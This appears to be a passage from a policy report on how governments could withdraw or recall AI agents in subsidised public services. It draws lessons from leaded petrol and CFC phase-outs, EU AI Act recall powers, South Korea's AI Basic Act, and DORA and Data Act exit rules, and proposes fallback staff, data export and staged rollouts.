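Leaded petrol and CFCs both had substitutes, but they are a poor sample for judging whether a substitute makes a withdrawal more likely to succeed, because they are famous for withdrawals that worked. Suppose governments try to withdraw 100 harmful technologies, 80 of which have a substitute, and 30% of attempts succeed whether or not there is a substitute. There would be 24 successes with a substitute and six without. A study of only the successes would find that 80% had a substitute, even though having one made no difference.

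The conclusion should also be tested against products that the law has not removed. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after drinkers had turned to illegal suppliers. Most governments have never tried to ban cigarettes, although their harm is as well documented as that of asbestos. In both cases, users wanted the product itself and would not have accepted a replacement. Drivers, by contrast, did not care whether their fuel contained lead as long as the engine ran. These cases fit the idea that substitutes matter, but they also suggest that users have to regard the substitute as equivalent. Some users of GPT-4o did not regard GPT-5 that way.

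A ban may also lead companies to develop a substitute. DuPont worked on replacements for CFCs when it expected regulation and cut back when it did not. Kerr and Newell's *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* followed refineries from 1971 to 1995. As Newell and Rogers summarize the results, refineries installed much more of the equipment that replaced lead in gasoline when the limits became stricter. Waiting for every refinery to be ready before tightening the limits would have taken much longer.

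However, the refineries were installing equipment that already existed, and DuPont had years of earlier research to build on. The chlorine industry has known for decades how to do without asbestos, yet some plants still use it. A deadline can hurry people into using a known alternative, but it is much less certain to produce one that nobody has invented. For AI, a firm date might persuade a ministry to train staff for unaided work, which it knows how to do, but it would be a gamble if the ministry needed a new kind of AI without the fault.

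### Where AI differs

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer on the same day. No government could remove every refrigerator or all wall insulation that quickly. A replacement model is also easier to deliver, because the supplier can copy software without waiting for a factory, although it may run short of processors.

AI models also go out of date much faster than cars. If a fault is not urgent, a supplier could fix it in the next model and let most users switch when they would have upgraded anyway, as drivers did when they bought new cars. Customers who have built software around one version will be slower to switch, as the Pentagon was with Claude.

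The speed of a central switch-off is also a danger. Every withdrawal in the table gave most users years to adjust, and German companies had over a decade to plan for the closure of the last reactors. If a supplier switched off an agent overnight, all its users would need an alternative the next morning. Some might also have lost skills while using the agent, a problem drivers did not have when they changed to unleaded petrol.

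Once a company has published a model's *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, it can't recall them, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. A ban could stop official distribution and deter businesses, but a private user could keep a copy on a single drive and give others perfect duplicates. Scientists found the source of illegal CFC-11, which came from factories, by sampling the air, but a model running in somebody's office gives off nothing that a distant monitoring station could detect.

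Large models need advanced processors, which only a few companies make, and data centres, which a government can count more easily than copies of a file. Governments therefore have some control over the most demanding systems, but less over smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.

AI also has no single substitute because it has many uses. Lead was used in gasoline for essentially one purpose, to raise octane, and replacing it still took several methods. In the final phase, one refining process supplied about 40% of the missing octane, other processes about 30%, and additives such as the chemical MTBE about a third. MTBE later contaminated groundwater, and many American states banned it. An AI agent may write letters, check code, explain a medical result and keep a lonely person company. A trained clerk could take over the letters but not the other three tasks.

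The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered the many uses of ozone-depleting chemicals separately and granted exemptions where no alternative existed. A government could do the same with AI, for instance by withdrawing a faulty model from benefit decisions while letting blind people continue to use it to read their post. Such exemptions would be harder to enforce for a general-purpose chatbot, because the permitted and forbidden uses may both be questions typed into the same window, whereas an inspector can easily tell an asthma inhaler from a can of hairspray.

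## Laws and contract terms that keep withdrawal possible

European regulators can order a company to remove an AI system that people already use. Few laws require those users to prepare for such an order, and the closest ones cover banks and cloud computing.

### Orders to withdraw or recall

In the EU's AI Act, *withdrawing* a system means stopping its further supply, while *recalling* it means taking it back from existing users or disabling it. When South Korea removed DeepSeek from app stores, existing users kept the app, so under these definitions the removal would have been only a withdrawal.

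Under the EU AI Act, the supplier must act first. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a supplier with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the organisations using it. High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. An agent that decides who gets a benefit would probably count as high-risk, while one that helps residents fill in the form might not.

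These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Systems that reach the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early, and a subsidy that speeds up adoption could leave more people using exempt systems. AI companies replace their models often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly, but only if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

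National regulators have been able to act against dangerous AI systems themselves since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. If a regulator finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the AI Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. If it does too little, the regulator can restrict, ban or recall the system, and other countries then have three months to object. However, regulators have fewer rules to enforce until the duties for high-risk systems start, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several countries have yet to appoint the necessary authorities.

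The Commission's AI Office regulates the best-known chatbots. With some exceptions, such as border control and the courts, it alone enforces the Act against companies whose product runs on their own model, as ChatGPT does. If Maltese officials found a dangerous fault in the subscriptions they had given out, they could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait four months to hear whether it would. The AI Office can also act sooner on its own initiative. It can enforce its orders with penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €20 billion. Authorities can separately use data protection law, as Italy did against ChatGPT in 2023.

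The Commission also has powers over general-purpose models, the large models that many products share. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reads this as a power to require these steps, with withdrawal or recall the most extreme. If the company instead offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

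All these powers apply to particular models and products. To remove AI from a task altogether, EU lawmakers have to prohibit the practice, as they did for AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The package containing that ban took about nine months to become law, and companies had another four months to comply before the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. If all current agents shared a fault, lawmakers might not have that much time.

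### South Korea's regulator is also the sponsor

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The science ministry can fine companies that fail to comply with its suspension or corrective orders, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency that helps exporters. These orders seem to target violations of the Act, so they may not let the ministry stop a lawful service that turns out to be dangerous. The Act treats some AI in public services as high-impact, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Parts of the free public-service agent may therefore be subject to extra duties.

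The ministry has promised to defer investigations and fines against companies for at least the first year, except in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim, a Seoul law firm, says this grace period also covers corrective orders. The free service opens before the grace period ends. A serious fault in it could well count as exceptional, but a gradual rise in wrong benefit advice might not.

The same ministry runs the free programme, so suspending one of the three services under the Act would mean acting against a supplier that it selected and is paying. As sponsor, it might also be able to stop a service by taking back the processors, depending on its agreements with the teams. But it has told the public that the programme must succeed, so an independent body may find it easier to act, as the privacy regulator did against DeepSeek.

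### Rules that prepare customers to leave

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022). The main provision, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), requires a firm's contracts to let it leave if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, shows security weaknesses, or changes in a way that could affect the service.

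For critical or important functions, the firm also needs an exit plan, which it must test and periodically review. The plan has to identify alternatives and set out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting the firm's business or harming its clients. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, citing the compliance vendor Copla, explains that a termination clause alone is not enough. Copla has an interest in finding firms unprepared, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that it has a point, since the order to stop using Claude was issued in a day but took seven months to carry out.

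The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest model for rules that keep withdrawal from a subsidised AI agent possible, but it mostly prepares firms to change suppliers. A bank could meet DORA's exit rules by replacing one company's AI with another's, even if none of its staff could still do the work without AI.

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch:

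| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Customer's notice | Two months at most |
| Move to the new service | 30 days, or up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible |
| Retrieval of data afterwards | At least 30 days |

The old supplier must keep the service running during the move, support the customer's exit strategy and let the customer take its data, even if the customer has used a free offer. The customer can extend the time allowed for the move once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them.

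A difficult move could take nine months under these rules, while a regulator can give a supplier no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system. A recall could therefore remove a service long before its customers were ready. The two laws have different purposes, but a second supplier or staff would still have to do the work until the move was finished.

The Data Act may also protect public programmes less than ordinary customers. Suppliers can still charge for switching if they built most of a service for one customer and do not sell it widely, which might describe an agent made for a single ministry. Test versions are exempt from all the switching rules, so a pilot may need its own exit clause. It is unclear how many AI assistants the rules cover. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) says the rules apply in practice to cloud services and similar products.

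The Data Act's rules may also become weaker. EU governments were still negotiating changes to them in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes proposed exemptions for some contracts made on or before 12 September 2025. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* mentions other proposed exemptions for small businesses.

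### What the free programmes promise about their own end

South Korea's official July announcement, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, mentions no end date, exit plan, data export or fallback service. The announcement is short, and the ministry's agreements with the three teams may be more detailed. But residents would benefit from knowing these terms before the launch, so they can decide how much to entrust to an AI agent.

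When OpenAI (2026) announced Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus, it did not explain what happens afterward or mention data export or a fallback. EU data protection law already lets people request a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided, so Maltese users have some right to export that data whatever the agreement says.

Malta's one-year limit applies to each person, and the programme has no announced end date. Since people finish the course at different times, their free years will also end at different times, which spreads out any disruption. The staggered endings would also let researchers compare people who have just lost the subscription with similar people who still have it.

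The end dates in the US OneGov programme apply only to prices. An agency can keep using a service by paying more, so passing the end date does not show whether it could stop. The individual agreements determine whether suppliers must also help with data export or a fallback.

### Matching the remedy to the dependence

| What makes withdrawal hard | Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
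| Ties to one supplier | A second supplier, already connected | Paying for and testing two systems | Does not help if both have the fault |
| Stored memory | Data export | Private data may leak in transit | Helps people switch but not stop |
| Lost skill | Staff who work unaided, and drills | Slower work | Occasional drills may preserve little skill |
| Harm that nobody has noticed | Staged rollout with a comparison group | Some people get the benefits later | May miss rare faults |
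| Political support for the programme | An end date | Uncertainty for users and suppliers | Politicians can extend it |

A second supplier protects against faults that affect only one company. Suppose each supplier's agent has a 5% chance of needing withdrawal in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both agents in the same year is 0.25%. But if one percentage point of that 5% comes from a weakness that all current models share, the chance of losing both is about 1.2%. With a third supplier, the chance of losing all three is still about 1%. Money for further suppliers would do more good if it were spent on a way to work without AI.

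Data export works best if the new service can use what the old one stored. An exported list of preferences is little use to someone who gives up the technology and goes back to clerks and paper forms. That person would get more from a plain-language list of unfinished errands, coming deadlines and accounts the agent can still access. The Data Act lets suppliers exclude some data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, and a supplier might argue that this exclusion covers the profile its assistant has inferred about a user.

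Aviation has long dealt with skill loss from automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft from trouble. The advice was not binding.

An office can fairly easily estimate how much output it would lose by having staff practice working without AI. If a clerk writes 30 letters a day with AI and 20 without, practicing one day in 20 reduces output by 1.7%, and one day in five by 6.7%. If skills fade as fast as in Park and colleagues' simulation, a monthly drill will do little to preserve them, though staff will still discover missing passwords and outdated forms. Clerks may also put off difficult cases until they can use AI again. To prevent this, a manager could have them decide last year's closed cases without AI, which would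 not delay anyone's application.

If a tenth of the clerks always worked without AI, output would be about 3.3% lower. This team would preserve the skilled non-users who mattered so much in Lambiotte's simulations. It would also help detect harm, because an office that assigned cases at random could compare the team's error rate with that of the clerks who use AI. But the team would handle only 7% of the letters, so it could not take over the other 93% overnight if the AI were withdrawn. It would have to handle urgent cases first and help retrain the other clerks.

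In a staged rollout, people who did not choose the supplier should decide whether to go on to the next stage. Otherwise, staff who have prepared for the expansion may treat a poor result as a reason for more training and go ahead anyway.

End dates are easy to extend, and the African fertilizer subsidies lasted longer than their advocates intended. A stronger clause would end the subsidy automatically unless the legislature voted to renew it after seeing evidence from the comparison group. However, users would hesitate to rely on an agent that might disappear, and some would miss out on benefits. The clause might also end a good programme during an unrelated political dispute.

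A regulator may still not use its powers. If a recall would stop benefit payments, accepting a promise from the supplier will look much safer, and sometimes it will be safer. A regulator can refuse a weak promise only if people can get their benefits some other way.

A fallback needs its own funding, preferably from the start. While nuclear power stations in the United States are still running, their owners have to provide for the cost of dismantling them. If South Korea set aside 5% of its planned 250 billion won for 2027, it would have 12.5 billion won, or about 245 won per resident, to keep counters open and keep staff in practice.
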